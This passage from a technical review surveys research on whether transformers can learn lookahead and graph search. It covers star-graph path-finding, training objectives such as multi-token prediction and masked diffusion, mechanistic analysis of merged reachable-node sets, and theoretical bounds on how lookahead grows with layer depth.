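Attention reaches only backward, so the hidden states of the edges can contain information about the goal only if the goal comes before the edges. But keeping each arm's edges together mainly makes the task easier, because the arm's first node is then always the same number of positions before the goal in the edge list, and the model can copy it without tracing the arm.

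In 2024, when all edges were shuffled, only networks without the one-way restriction on attention learned the task. The most successful kind, in which every position can attend to every other, learned it in 91 to 100 per cent of runs after Frydenlund enlarged the network and showed it each graph with more than one goal. Frydenlund also proved that a one-way transformer can solve the task by writing a solution in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to transformer layers. One-way transformers therefore fail because training doesn't find a solution that the architecture can compute.

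A year later, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got one-way transformers to learn the task with shuffled edges. These networks had eight layers, saw the goal before the graph, and trained on a constant supply of new graphs. With ordinary training they still guessed, even on graphs of nine nodes. Several changes, each sufficient without the others, made small graphs learnable:

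- hiding some of the revealed nodes during training, or replacing them with random ones
- training the network to rank all remaining nodes of the path in order, above the nodes of other arms
- training on trees with extra forks and testing on star graphs
- choosing the training goal at random from anywhere along the arm
- mixing arms of different lengths in the training data

According to Frydenlund, all of these changes work because they give the network easier versions of the task to practise on. If the goal in the example is 50 instead of 34, a single backward lookup leads to 29. A network that has learned this lookup needs only one more for goal 34. Hiding 29 has a similar effect, because the network can then find 50 by stepping back once from 34. The original set-up lacks these easier versions because the revealed nodes turn all but one of the predictions into copying, which Frydenlund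 calls supervision adulteration.

The explanation also accounts for the contrast with the tree network, which could learn from forks close to the goal, whereas a star graph has no such forks.

Choosing the goal at random is the most informative of these changes. The network still receives every earlier node of the path during training, so the shortcut remains available, but it learns to choose the right arm anyway. Training therefore doesn't need to block the shortcut if it includes simpler cases from which the network can learn the chain. At test time, the goal is again at the end of the arm and the network must output the first node before any other, so its success counts as lookahead.

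In one of Frydenlund's experiments, networks had to list the first and last node of every arm before giving the path, and only 4 of 80 learned the task. They correctly identified the set of first nodes and the set of last nodes but could not match them up. Matching them requires only following each arm, not choosing between arms, so Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is tracing an arm, not planning. By the definition of lookahead used here, however, tracing the arm before naming its first node is the lookahead the task requires.

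### Is next-token prediction at fault?

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends well beyond graphs. For example, a novelist may have to plan a backstory before writing the conflict that the backstory later resolves. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but did not test, that a model trained by teacher forcing would learn to write the resolution from the text before it without learning to plan the backstory. Frydenlund calls this conjecture unfounded or at least extremely limited, because small changes to the data make the graph task learnable, and most of those changes keep both teacher forcing and next-token prediction.

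None of these changes kept working as the arms grew longer or more numerous, in experiments with at most 5 arms and 15 nodes per arm. Whether they work also depends on other settings. When Frydenlund went back to a fixed set of training graphs, 100 node names and the goal placed after the graph, random goals helped only 3 of 20 networks. This may be why Hu and colleagues saw no benefit from the same change.

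*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), which Nagarajan co-wrote, maintains that the next-token objective fails on star graphs even with enough data. A much larger experiment by Trainin, Abend and colleagues contradicted this in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026). They trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on up to 50 million different star graphs, and in most settings the networks got more than 95 per cent of paths exactly right. The networks had to learn to predict the edge list as well as the path, and training on the same number of graphs failed when the loss counted only the path. It is unknown why the edge list helps so much.

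Accuracy in these runs rose in two jumps with a long plateau between them. Trainin and colleagues interpret the first jump as the network learning to look up single edges, and the second as it combining those lookups to find the first node. If so, the networks learned lookahead after the cheat, the order that should make lookahead so hard to learn. The argument about lost signal does not strictly rule this out, because it assumes that only the first node is left to learn from, whereas here the edge list also provided a signal. The number of graphs needed also rose steeply with graph size. Next-token prediction can therefore teach lookahead on star graphs, but it does so very inefficiently on data of this kind.

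### Training on more than the next token

Other researchers have changed the training objective. What their results show depends on what the model can see when it chooses the first node. If it chooses correctly when it can see no other node of the path and the order of the edges doesn't reveal the answer, it must have computed the later steps internally.

Multi-token prediction adds output heads that predict tokens further ahead. With two heads, a model that has reached node 40 in the example must predict both 29 and the node after it, 50, before it has seen 29. At test time, the model uses only the first head and writes one node at a time. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with next-token training on graphs with two arms of five nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent regardless of the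 amount of data. With one extra head, it reached 100 per cent after training on 500,000 graphs.

Huang and colleagues also explain how the extra head can produce this result, using a simplified two-layer transformer on graphs with two arms of three nodes, where the model only has to find the node between start and goal. The extra head has to predict the goal from the first layer's output, so training pushes the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer then learns to look up the node before the goal. Under next-token training, the signals for the two layers are mixed, and neither layer learns its part. The proof covers only this smallest case, but an eight-layer network trained on G(5, 5) showed the same attention patterns.

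They also tested binary trees, which branch at every step, so the revealed nodes no longer determine the next one. Next-token training began to work on these trees, as Frydenlund's account predicts. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network, so its advantage does not come only from blocking the cheat.

The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues has one network that reads the beginning of a sequence forward and another that reads its end backward. It learns to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end. For example, if the end is just 34, the token before it is 50, so predicting that token trains a backward lookup. At test time the end is empty, and the model generates the path from the start like any other model. It solved G(2, 5), G(5, 5) and G(2, 20). When Hu and colleagues removed either the backward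 network or the prediction of the previous token, performance dropped to the level of guessing.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a transformer together with a small auxiliary network. The auxiliary network receives the transformer's hidden state at one token, plus the next token, and predicts the hidden state at that next token. Given the state at node 40 and the token 29, it must predict a state from which the transformer can produce 50. Because the auxiliary network has no access to the graph, the state at 40 must already contain what comes after 29. The transformer doesn't need the auxiliary network after training.

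This method solved close to 100 per cent of G(2, 10), G(5, 5) and G(7, 7) graphs with the original 200,000 training graphs and 100 node names. The Belief State Transformer failed on the largest of these, and multi-token prediction did not solve all three types. Teoh and colleagues note that the Belief State Transformer's earlier results came from an easier set-up, with 50 node names and new graphs at every training step.

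All three methods produce lookahead by this standard, because the trained models correctly output the first node before any other on new graphs. For the Belief State Transformer and next-latent prediction, the only evidence on star graphs is accuracy, so the steps their layers carry out are unknown. Frydenlund also argues that star graphs are a poor test of new planning methods because so many small changes solve them. A method that succeeds has supplied the missing training signal, but the lack of that signal may not be what limits models on other planning problems.

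### Diffusion models begin at the easy end

Masked diffusion models can generate tokens in any order, not just left to right. During training, they learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, and every position can attend to every other. To produce an answer, they start with all its tokens hidden and reveal them over several passes, starting with the highest-confidence predictions.

Trainin and colleagues found that diffusion models need far fewer star graphs to learn the task than left-to-right models, and that the gap widens as the graphs get larger. They also recorded the order in which the diffusion models generated the nodes, which consistently ran from the goal back to the start. In the example, such a model would write 34, then 50, then 29, and each step would be a single lookup. Generating the path in this order amounts to the reversed task that Bachmann and Nagarajan's models learned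 easily.

Two further experiments confirm this. When Trainin and colleagues asked for only the first node, so that the model couldn't write the later nodes beforehand, the diffusion models needed about as many training graphs as the left-to-right models. They also made a diffusion model reveal several nodes per pass on G(2, 20). Average accuracy per node was 99.6 per cent with two nodes, 75.6 per cent with four and 35.6 per cent with eight. With eight, accuracy in the middle of the path fell to roughly 4 per cent. The model could not reliably trace several edges within one pass. Trainin and colleagues conclude that it found an efficient shortcut rather than learning to look ahead.

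The shortcut can adapt to the graph's shape. On graphs with a fork at both ends and a known midpoint, the diffusion model started at the midpoint and worked outward in both directions. However, *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that path-finding results varied widely during training. It also reports that imposing left-to-right order within parts of the answer can hurt performance, because the answer is easier to produce from right to left.

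### Thinking for several passes before each token

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes latent lookahead training, which gives the model more computation before it outputs a token by feeding its hidden state back into its input several times. The first of these hidden states is trained to predict the next token, the second to predict the token after that, and so on. The states can attend to one another in both directions, so a prediction about a later token can still change the next one.

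Noci and colleagues tested this on other planning tasks, not on star graphs. The task closest to star graphs is ProsQA, in which the model must decide which of two nodes can be reached from a given root in a directed graph. A two-layer transformer scored 91.8 per cent with the method and 80.5 per cent with next-token training. On full-size Sudoku the scores were 35.5 and 12.5 per cent, and on mazes 21.5 and 18.5 per cent.

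Extra computation explains only part of the gain. On 4×4 Sudokus, the two-layer network reached 89 per cent with 15 recursive passes, while an ordinary 32-layer transformer with similar computation per token reached 80 per cent. The task stays the same and the model gets better at taking later tokens into account, so it does seem to gain lookahead. But it spreads this work over many passes, so its scores don't measure how far a transformer can look ahead in a single pass.

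The method helped much less with language models that had already had ordinary pretraining. When Noci and colleagues added it while fine-tuning models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, results on mathematics and logic were mixed, and Sudoku did not improve. They suggest that pretrained models may already have learned some lookahead implicitly, so the new objective would have less to add.

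## Transformers that track every reachable node at once

In most graphs, unlike in trees and star graphs, several edges can lead into the same node, so a model has to follow several routes whether it searches from the start or the goal. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Abulhair Saparov, Srushti Pawar and colleagues trained small transformers on such graphs, with directed edges and no cycles, and worked out how the successful models find a path. The prompt lists the edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal. The model outputs only the next node on a path to the goal. It is never given the rest of the path, so it can't copy nodes from it.

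### A formula for lookahead

Saparov and colleagues measure the difficulty of each example by its lookahead L:

L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|)

P is the path from the start to the goal. Each Sᵢ is a path that leaves the start and has no other node in common with P. The bars stand for length in edges. Here again is the seven-node graph with start S and goal G:

S→A, S→B, A→C, A→D, C→D, B→E, E→G

P is S→B→E→G, with three edges. The competing paths through A are S→A→D, with two edges, and S→A→C→D, with three. The longest competing path has three edges, so L = min(3, 3) = 3. If A had no onward edges, the only competing path would be S→A, and L = min(3, 1) = 1. A model could then rule out A and choose B without finding G. L would still be 1 if G were 50 edges away, so a long path does not by itself require much lookahead. In a star graph, L is the length of an arm.

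The formula counts the steps of a search that moves forward from the start along all branches at once. A model that chains backward from the goal may need more steps. In the example with the distant goal, it would have to trace nearly all 50 edges.

### Random, star-shaped and balanced graphs

Saparov and colleagues generated three kinds of training graphs with up to 41 nodes. For the random graphs, they put the nodes in order and gave each node between one and four parents, drawn from the nodes before it. They then shuffled the nodes' names and picked a start and a goal at random.

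Random graphs seldom require much lookahead. L is the smaller of two lengths, so a high value requires two long paths out of the same node. Each node's parents are chosen from all the nodes before it, so the 40th node is as likely to have the 2nd as a parent as the 39th, and most paths have only a few edges, which skip many nodes. In 10 million random graphs with 41 nodes, L was usually 1 or 2. Higher values were exponentially rarer, and values above 6 almost never occurred.

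The same is true of some benchmarks for language models. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, a follow-up that Saparov co-wrote, examined the NLGraph benchmark, whose graphs connect each pair of nodes with a fixed probability p. In such a graph with N nodes, the average path length is about

(ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + 0.5

The graphs in the benchmark's hard category have at least 26 nodes and a p of at least 0.3. For these values, the formula gives 2.68 / 2.05 + 0.5, or about 1.8. Lookahead cannot exceed path length, so even the hard problems require fewer than two steps of lookahead on average.

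The second kind of training graph is a star whose number of arms and arm length vary from one example to the next. The third kind, the balanced distribution, makes every lookahead equally common and removes patterns that could serve as shortcuts. The generator first picks a lookahead L and builds a path of L edges from start to goal, plus one or more competing branches of L or L + 1 edges. At this stage, the start has no incoming edge and every other node has exactly one. To hide this pattern, the generator adds a chain that leads into the start, and then extra nodes with up to three parents and three children each. The extra nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many edges, so a model can't rely on all nodes having few. L can be at most 20, because two paths of 20 edges from the same start use all 41 nodes.

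### How far each model could look

The models had six layers with one attention head each. Saparov and colleagues trained one on each kind of graph, and a fourth on balanced graphs with a lookahead of at most 12. Each model saw 883 million examples, generated during training, so it could not get by on memorised graphs. The table shows accuracy on new graphs, in per cent:

| Training graphs | Random | Star | Balanced, L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 12 | L = 14 | L = 16 | L = 20 |
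|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The model trained on random graphs scores nearly perfectly on random graphs, but tests on balanced graphs show that it can handle a lookahead of four steps and fails at five. Its scores rise again at higher lookaheads only because guessing gets easier. From 14 steps on, a 41-node graph has room for only one full-length competing branch, so a guess is right half the time.

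The model trained on star graphs scored at least 92 per cent at every lookahead on the balanced test, but only 65 per cent on random graphs. Balanced graphs have a star at their core, which may be why the model did well on them. It was trained on star graphs with arms of many lengths and could attend in both directions, unlike Bachmann and Nagarajan's transformers, which did no better than chance on star graphs. Both conditions also helped in Frydenlund's experiments.

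The model trained on up to 12 steps scored 99 per cent at 13 steps, 96 at 14, 84 at 15 and 67 at 16. From 17 steps on, it did no better than chance. It has as many layers as the model that handles 20 steps, so its training data must have set this limit.

### Rebuilding the computation for one input

Unlike causal scrubbing, the method that Saparov and colleagues developed doesn't start from a hypothesis about the algorithm. For each input, it produces a computation graph, which records which token passed information to which other token in each layer, and why:

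1. Run the model and record its attention weights and logits.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight at the final token to zero, and then to a large value. If either change lowers the logit of the model's answer enough, mark the weight as important.
3. Do the same in the earlier layers, and also mark a weight if changing it affects the important weights in the last layer.
4. Find out what each important weight depends on. Replace one node's name throughout the prompt with an unused name, or erase the information about one token's position, and check whether the match between the two tokens changes.
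5. Starting from the first layer, keep only those attention steps that rely on information the tokens could already have received, and that connect to the output through other such steps.

For example, suppose the token for G attends strongly to the token for E. If renaming E weakens the match from both sides, then both hidden states contain E and the head uses it to connect them. Unlike a probe, this test shows what information the head uses.

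The method requires a lot of computation because it tests each attention weight with separate forward passes, and a six-layer model with 128 input tokens has 98,304 attention weights per input. Saparov and colleagues applied it only to their small models. The results also depend on the thresholds they chose for what counts as an important change.

### Merging sets of nodes

Saparov and colleagues proposed that each node's hidden state holds a set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer enlarges these sets. Attention copies information from a node at the edge of the current set, and the hidden state then holds the union of both nodes' sets. If both sets extend r steps, the union extends 2r steps. The sets can also run backward, so that each node's hidden state holds the nodes that lead to it.

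Consider a graph in which 0→1→2→…→8 leads to the goal, node 8, and 0→9→10→…→16 leads nowhere. The start is 0, and L is 8. In the backward version, the goal's set grows like this:

| Layer | Node the goal copies from | Nodes already known to lead to that node | Nodes now known to lead to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | none | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 6, 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 4, 5 | 4 to 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 7 |

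After four layers, the goal's set includes node 1 but not node 9, so the model should move to 1. The fourth merge adds four nodes at once because node 4 has already been collecting its own predecessors. Every node does this in parallel, whether or not the result is useful. In the tree network, the direct climb from the goal covers only one edge per layer.

Six layers would cover 32 steps if every merge were as large as possible. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that each added layer can double the distance a transformer checks before each move.

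Saparov and colleagues examined 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9 to see whether trained models work forward or backward. In the model trained on all lookaheads, nodes on the correct path mostly copied from one step earlier in layers 1 and 2, two steps earlier in layer 3, and four steps earlier in layer 4, which is the backward pattern in the table. The model trained on up to 12 steps seemed to work backward in layers 1 and 4 but forward in layers 2 and 3. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction depends on a network's random initial weights.

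### How often the algorithm appeared

Saparov and colleagues counted an input as explained by the algorithm if, for every node on the correct path, an unbroken series of merges carried information from that node's token to the final token. They checked 100 graphs at each lookahead from 1 to 19, and 100 random graphs. In the model trained on all lookaheads, 92 to 99 per cent of each set met this criterion. In a model with random weights, at most 5 per cent of any set did.

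The untrained model shows that the method does not find merging everywhere, but the method does find it in models that often give wrong answers. On balanced graphs with a lookahead of 5, the model trained on random graphs was right 26 per cent of the time, yet the method counted 88 per cent of inputs as explained by the algorithm. The model trained on up to 12 steps was at chance on graphs with a lookahead of 19, where the explained share was 84 per cent. A complete series of merges therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses the result to choose correctly. The method also discards attention steps that are neither merges nor copies from nodes reachable from the start or the goal, so it could miss another mechanism operating at the same time. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that their models may use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs.

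Many merges were also smaller than they could have been. In the example above, the goal might copy from node 7 again in layer 3 instead of from node 6. Node 7's set would then contain 5 and 6, and the goal's set would reach back three steps instead of four. In the model trained on all lookaheads, 69 to 86 per cent of merges combined the largest sets available. The model has more layers than it needs for 20 steps, so training does not require every merge to be as large as possible. Saparov and colleagues use this to explain why the model trained on up to 12 steps fails on longer problems, arguing that it learned merges just good enough for its training graphs.

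### Which graphs teach the algorithm

The success of training on balanced graphs suggests that models learn to search once shortcuts no longer work. Frydenlund instead suspects that, as with star graphs, models learn to search because they also train on easier versions of the task, and that balanced graphs are especially good practice because their shorter searches closely resemble the longer ones. On this view, shortcuts are more a symptom of poor training data than the cause of failure. Saparov and colleagues' results fit both explanations, because their balanced distribution both removes shortcuts and includes every lookahead from 1 up.

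Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that overly hard graphs can push a model towards a shortcut. Their transformers receive an undirected graph and must decide for every pair of nodes whether a path connects them. A two-layer model trained on random graphs with 20 nodes was almost always right about new random graphs, but it almost never got every pair right when the graph was two separate chains of ten nodes each.

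Ye and colleagues showed that, in a simplified transformer, training strengthens two competing methods. One combines short connections into longer ones, much as merging does, and can cover at most nine steps with two layers. The other predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. When connected nodes are more than nine steps apart, only the second method gives the right answer, so training on too many such examples strengthens this shortcut. When Ye and colleagues removed graphs with longer distances from the training data, an ordinary two-layer transformer also learned to handle the separate chains.

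Training on graphs that were too easy also failed. A one-layer model can cover three steps, but one trained only on graphs with distances of up to two failed at three. Like the model that learned 12 steps and managed 14, it used less of its depth than it could have. The results from Ye and colleagues, which come from a different task and analysis, are independent evidence that transformers can learn to compute reachability in parallel.

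### Larger graphs and larger models

Saparov and colleagues then tested whether training still works on larger graphs. For each maximum graph size, they trained 14 eight-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, and counted how many reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on the training distribution within 236 million examples. The share of models that succeeded fell as the graphs got larger and was close to zero for the largest, which had about 50 nodes.

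The models have enough layers for the algorithm but usually don't learn it in training. A graph with 49 nodes has a lookahead of at most 24, and six layers of well-chosen merges would cover 32 steps. The shortcut that Ye and colleagues describe arises when distances exceed what the layers can cover, so it doesn't explain these failures.

Making the models larger did not clearly help them learn to solve the full task. On graphs with up to 31 nodes, Saparov and colleagues compared models with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, using four seeds for each size. The larger models needed fewer examples to reach a loss of about 1, roughly the loss from guessing between two or three neighbours. But the number of further examples needed to reach a full solution had no clear relation to model size. Results were similar when each edge was a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus"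 and the model had to find the next step of a proof.

All of these models could attend in both directions, unlike most language models. In a shuffled edge list, 6→7 may come after 7→8. With one-way attention, the tokens of 7→8 then can't receive information from 6→7, so a later position has to connect the two edges. Frydenlund showed that this makes learning harder. One-way transformers that failed on fully shuffled star graphs learned the task when the edges of each arm appeared in order, even with edges from other arms in between.

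Saparov and colleagues therefore repeated the scaling experiments on models with one-way attention and a standard position encoding, using two seeds per setting. These models also had more trouble as graphs grew, and adding parameters did not help. The repeated experiments tested only how learning changes with graph and model size. The evidence that models merge reachable sets comes from models with two-way attention, so whether one-way models learn the same algorithm is still unknown.

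### Writing out the search

Saparov and colleagues also tested whether writing out the search helps. They used depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then returns to the last node with an unexplored edge. The model received the graph and the nodes visited so far, and had to predict the next node to visit.

Three layers were enough to learn this task at every graph size tested, up to 47 nodes, but it was harder to learn on larger graphs. On graphs with up to 35 nodes, bigger models needed fewer examples, but each example took more computation, so the total computation for training did not fall.

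Ordinary random graphs rarely required the model to return from a long dead end, just as they rarely required long lookahead. A seven-layer model trained on them was right 84 per cent of the time when the dead end contained one node, but only 15 per cent of the time when it contained 15 nodes. Inserting blank tokens at random places in the list of visited nodes raised accuracy on the 15-node dead ends to 87 per cent, but did not solve the problem with larger graphs.

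In a second format, the model alternated between selecting a visited node that still had an unvisited child and naming an unvisited child of that node. Models did well at selecting a node but poorly at naming a child when the graph was large. Naming a child requires no lookahead, because the model only has to find an edge from the selected node whose other end is not on the list of visited nodes. So part of the difficulty with large graphs must come from finding the right edge rather than planning several steps ahead.

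### From small models to large ones

Saparov and colleagues conclude that larger transformers will not learn to search robustly through standard training. Their largest model had about 60 million parameters, and they concede that much larger models might learn to do so. They suggest gradually increasing the difficulty during training, or reusing the same layers. Additionally training the models to predict the edge list, which worked for Trainin and colleagues on star graphs, might help.

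Rameshkumar and colleagues tested the prediction on large language models, using graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2 to 16 branches at the start. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and three models trained to reason in writing: DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and o3. On NLGraph's hard category, where lookahead is low, o3-mini found 99 per cent of the paths and R1 found 96 per cent. On the new graphs, every model's accuracy eventually collapsed. The reasoning models stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than the other two, and the drop came at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, or earlier with more branches. When o3 had to choose between two branches at lookaheads of 300 and 512, it found 10 per cent of the paths.

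These results only partly support the prediction. The large models broke down as problems grew, but before that the reasoning models solved problems requiring several times the lookahead that fits in a 41-node graph. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The experiment also provides little evidence about lookahead inside a forward pass, because the reasoning models wrote out their search. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 reasoning traces in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed, all on graphs with a lookahead of at least 300. In 15 of them, R1 overlooked an edge partway along a route, and in 5 it missed one of the edges leaving the start. The models failed even on long chains with no branches, which require no lookahead, but were almost always right when the prompt listed a chain's edges in order. Like the small models that wrote out their search,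 they had trouble finding the next edge in a long, shuffled list.

Rameshkumar and colleagues came closer to testing latent lookahead by turning the same graphs into proofs and asking only for the next step. GPT-4o answered in fewer than ten tokens on average, so it had little room to write out a search. With two or four branches, its accuracy at high lookaheads was about the same as random guessing. R1 and o3 could reason at length, but their accuracy also began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64.

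Frydenlund, who met similar scaling problems on star graphs, warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general. Node names in these tasks are arbitrary, so only the edge list shows which nodes are connected. Frydenlund suspects that meaningful names would make it much easier to construct a path.

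## How much lookahead each added layer allows in theory

The tree network's climb gains one step of range per layer, while merging reachable sets can double the range with each layer. Training produced both of these mechanisms, but theorists ask what the best possible weights could do with a given number of layers, and what no weights could do. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Xutao Ma and Somayeh Sojoudi answer part of this question for transformers that search a directed graph by writing out their moves. They also provide computer-checked versions of their proofs.

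### Depth-first search as written moves

Depth-first search, which Saparov and colleagues' models also learned to write out, needs one rule: move to an unvisited child of the current node or, if there is none, go back to the parent, the node from which the search first entered the current one. Here again is the seven-node graph with start S and goal G:

S→A, S→B, A→C, A→D, C→D, B→E, E→G

A search that tries children in alphabetical order writes A, C, D, C, A, S, B, E, G. This takes nine moves, although the shortest path takes three. The written moves also serve as the model's memory of which nodes it has visited.

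The rule requires no lookahead, but a model with enough layers could check before each move whether the goal is within a certain number of steps of one of the children. Ma and Sojoudi define a search with lookahead L that moves to an unvisited child if the goal is at most L − 1 steps from that child, and otherwise follows the ordinary rule. On the seven-node graph, the goal is two steps from B, so a model with L = 3 goes straight to B and finishes in three moves. A model with L = 2 starts with A and makes all nine moves.

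### Why one layer needs so much width

Ma and Sojoudi measure a layer's size as the product of its number of heads, the width of its hidden states and the number of bits per stored number. This size limits how much information one attention layer can deliver to a single position. They prove that on dense graphs with N nodes, where the number of edges grows as N², a one-layer transformer needs a size of order N² to carry out depth-first search. Finding a node's only child is a much simpler task, but it also requires a size of order N².

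The prompt stores the two ends of each edge in separate tokens. In the first layer, an edge's second token has not yet received any information about where the edge starts, so how much a head copies from that token can't depend on the edge's start. The head therefore can't pick out the right edge and would have to copy information about all of them.

The proof turns this into a two-player game. Alice has M secret bits and Bob needs one of them, but Alice doesn't know which, so any single message that always lets Bob find his bit must contain on the order of M bits. Ma and Sojoudi encode each of Alice's bits in the end node of an edge, and Bob marks the bit he wants by making its edge start at a special node. If a one-layer transformer could find the end of the marked edge, Alice could send Bob her tokens' contribution to each head's output, and Bob could work out the answer. The length of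 this message is proportional to the layer's size, so the layer's size must be at least of order M. M can be of order N², because a dense graph has room for that many such edges.

How much lookahead each added layer allows in theory depends on how the prompt presents the graph. Yang and colleagues trained a transformer to look up parents in a tree, and it needed only one layer because its input already joined the two ends of each edge.

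### How two layers carry out the search

With two layers, a size of order N log N is enough. As in the tree network, the first layer joins the two ends of each edge. It also adds to each written move the node before it. Two heads in the second layer then score the candidates for the next move:

- The forward head gives two points to every child of the current node and takes away two points each time a node appears among the written moves.
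- The backtracking head gives one point to a node each time the search came from it to the current node, and takes away one point each time the search left the current node for it.

Negative totals count as zero for each head. Suppose the model has written S, A, C, D, C while searching the seven-node graph. The forward head gives D two points for being a child of C and subtracts them because the search has already visited D. The backtracking head cancels the move from C to D and back, which leaves one point for A, so the model correctly writes A. If C had an unvisited child, that child would have had two points and the model would have written it instead.

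Going from 100 to 1,000 nodes multiplies N² by 100 but N log N by only 15. No model could use much less than N log N, because it must distinguish 2^N possible sets of visited nodes, which takes N bits. The reduction is in the width of each layer, but Ma and Sojoudi point out that their weight matrices have order N² entries in both models, so they do not claim that the two-layer model has fewer parameters or runs faster.

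### How further layers double the range

For three or more layers, Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer with k layers that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before each move. For every edge, it stores the set of nodes reachable from each end. With six layers, the construction works like this:

| Layer | What it does | Steps covered from each child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joins the ends of each edge and copies the goal to every position | 0 |
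| 2 | Collects the children of both ends, and scores the ordinary moves | 1 |
| 3 | Adds the sets of all nodes already in each set | 2 |
| 4 | Does the same again | 4 |
| 5 | Does the same again | 8 |
| 6 | Checks whether each child's set contains the goal, and picks the move | 8 |

Merging sets that cover four steps gives sets that cover eight, as in Saparov and colleagues' trained models. The step from the current node to the child brings the total to nine.

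Three of the k layers prepare the sets or choose the move, and each of the other k − 3 doubles the range, so the lookahead is 2^(k−3) + 1 steps. A network that climbs one edge per layer covers k − 1 steps. The two methods cover the same distance with three layers (two steps) and four layers (three steps). With five layers, doubling covers five steps and climbing covers four. With eight, doubling covers 33 and climbing covers seven.

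The formula gives the lookahead that some set of weights can achieve, but other weights might achieve more with the same number of layers. The construction also assumes that every position can attend to every other, which is not the case in most language models. It stores how many ways it has found to reach a node, not just whether it has found one, so the numbers can become very large. For six layers and 41 nodes, the proof bounds them at about 10²⁵.

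Looking further ahead does not guarantee a short path either, because the model tests only whether the goal is within range of a child. In a graph with edges S→A, S→G and A→G and goal G, both A and G pass the test with a lookahead of two. If A comes first in the order, the model takes two moves from S to reach a goal one step away.

To calculate how much lookahead could shorten a search, Ma and Sojoudi consider a stricter rule that always picks the child closest to the goal. If n nodes are reachable from the start and n is at least L + 2, the shortest path divided by the number of moves is, in the worst case:

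(L + 1) / (2n − L − 3)

For 41 reachable nodes, this ratio is 0.03 with L = 1, 0.14 with L = 9 and 0.74 with L = 33. They have not shown that k layers can carry out this stricter rule with the same range.

### Why the number of layers must grow with the graph

The doubling construction is consistent with earlier results on graph connectivity, the task of deciding whether a path leads from one node to another. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer can do this without writing any intermediate steps if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. The construction records whether each pair of nodes is connected by a path of up to 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each doubling takes two layers, and the rest of the computation takes 18. A model with 32 layers can handle graphs with 128 nodes, and one with 80 layers can handle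 about 2.1 billion nodes. But a graph with n nodes also requires n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 nodes.

A fixed number of layers is probably not enough for graphs of every size. Under standard assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what fixed-depth circuits can, and most complexity theorists believe that such circuits cannot decide reachability in directed graphs. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) notes that even simpler circuits can check whether a single move follows an edge. A shallow model can therefore easily make legal moves without being able to tell whether they lead to the goal. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, widening the layers would help only if the width grew faster than any power of the graph's size.

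In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, two layers can still search a graph of any size because the model may write up to 2N − 2 moves. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that on a task called chain identification, any fixed number of layers fails if the model must answer immediately, but a single layer succeeds if the model writes out the steps. However, Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model is still subject to the limits of fixed-depth circuits.

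Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a network of computers, each with limited memory, can simulate a transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds of communication. Computer scientists conjecture that such a network needs on the order of log N rounds to distinguish one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of half that length. If the conjecture is true, transformers need on the order of log N layers to decide whether a graph of N nodes is connected, unless they are very wide.

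*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves its result without relying on unproven conjectures, but for a more complicated task, in which a model with one-way attention must apply L functions in sequence. A model with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of the input length, while a model with L + 1 layers can be exponentially smaller. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), it appears to be an open question whether a proof without conjectures is possible for the simpler task of following a chain of k links.

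Ye and colleagues study a simplified transformer that decides whether two nodes in an undirected graph are connected. With k layers, it can handle distances of up to 3^k steps, and they prove that no choice of nonnegative weights can do better. Trained models matched this limit, with at least 99 per cent accuracy up to 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three. The range triples with each layer because attention can match two nodes whose reachable sets overlap, which already doubles the distance, and then copy a set that extends further. An overlap proves that the nodes are connected only when every edge can be followed both ways, so this method doesn't carry over to directed graphs.

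The table below compares the formulas. The row for a chain of lookups comes from a construction by Sanford and colleagues in which each token points to an earlier one and there are no branches.

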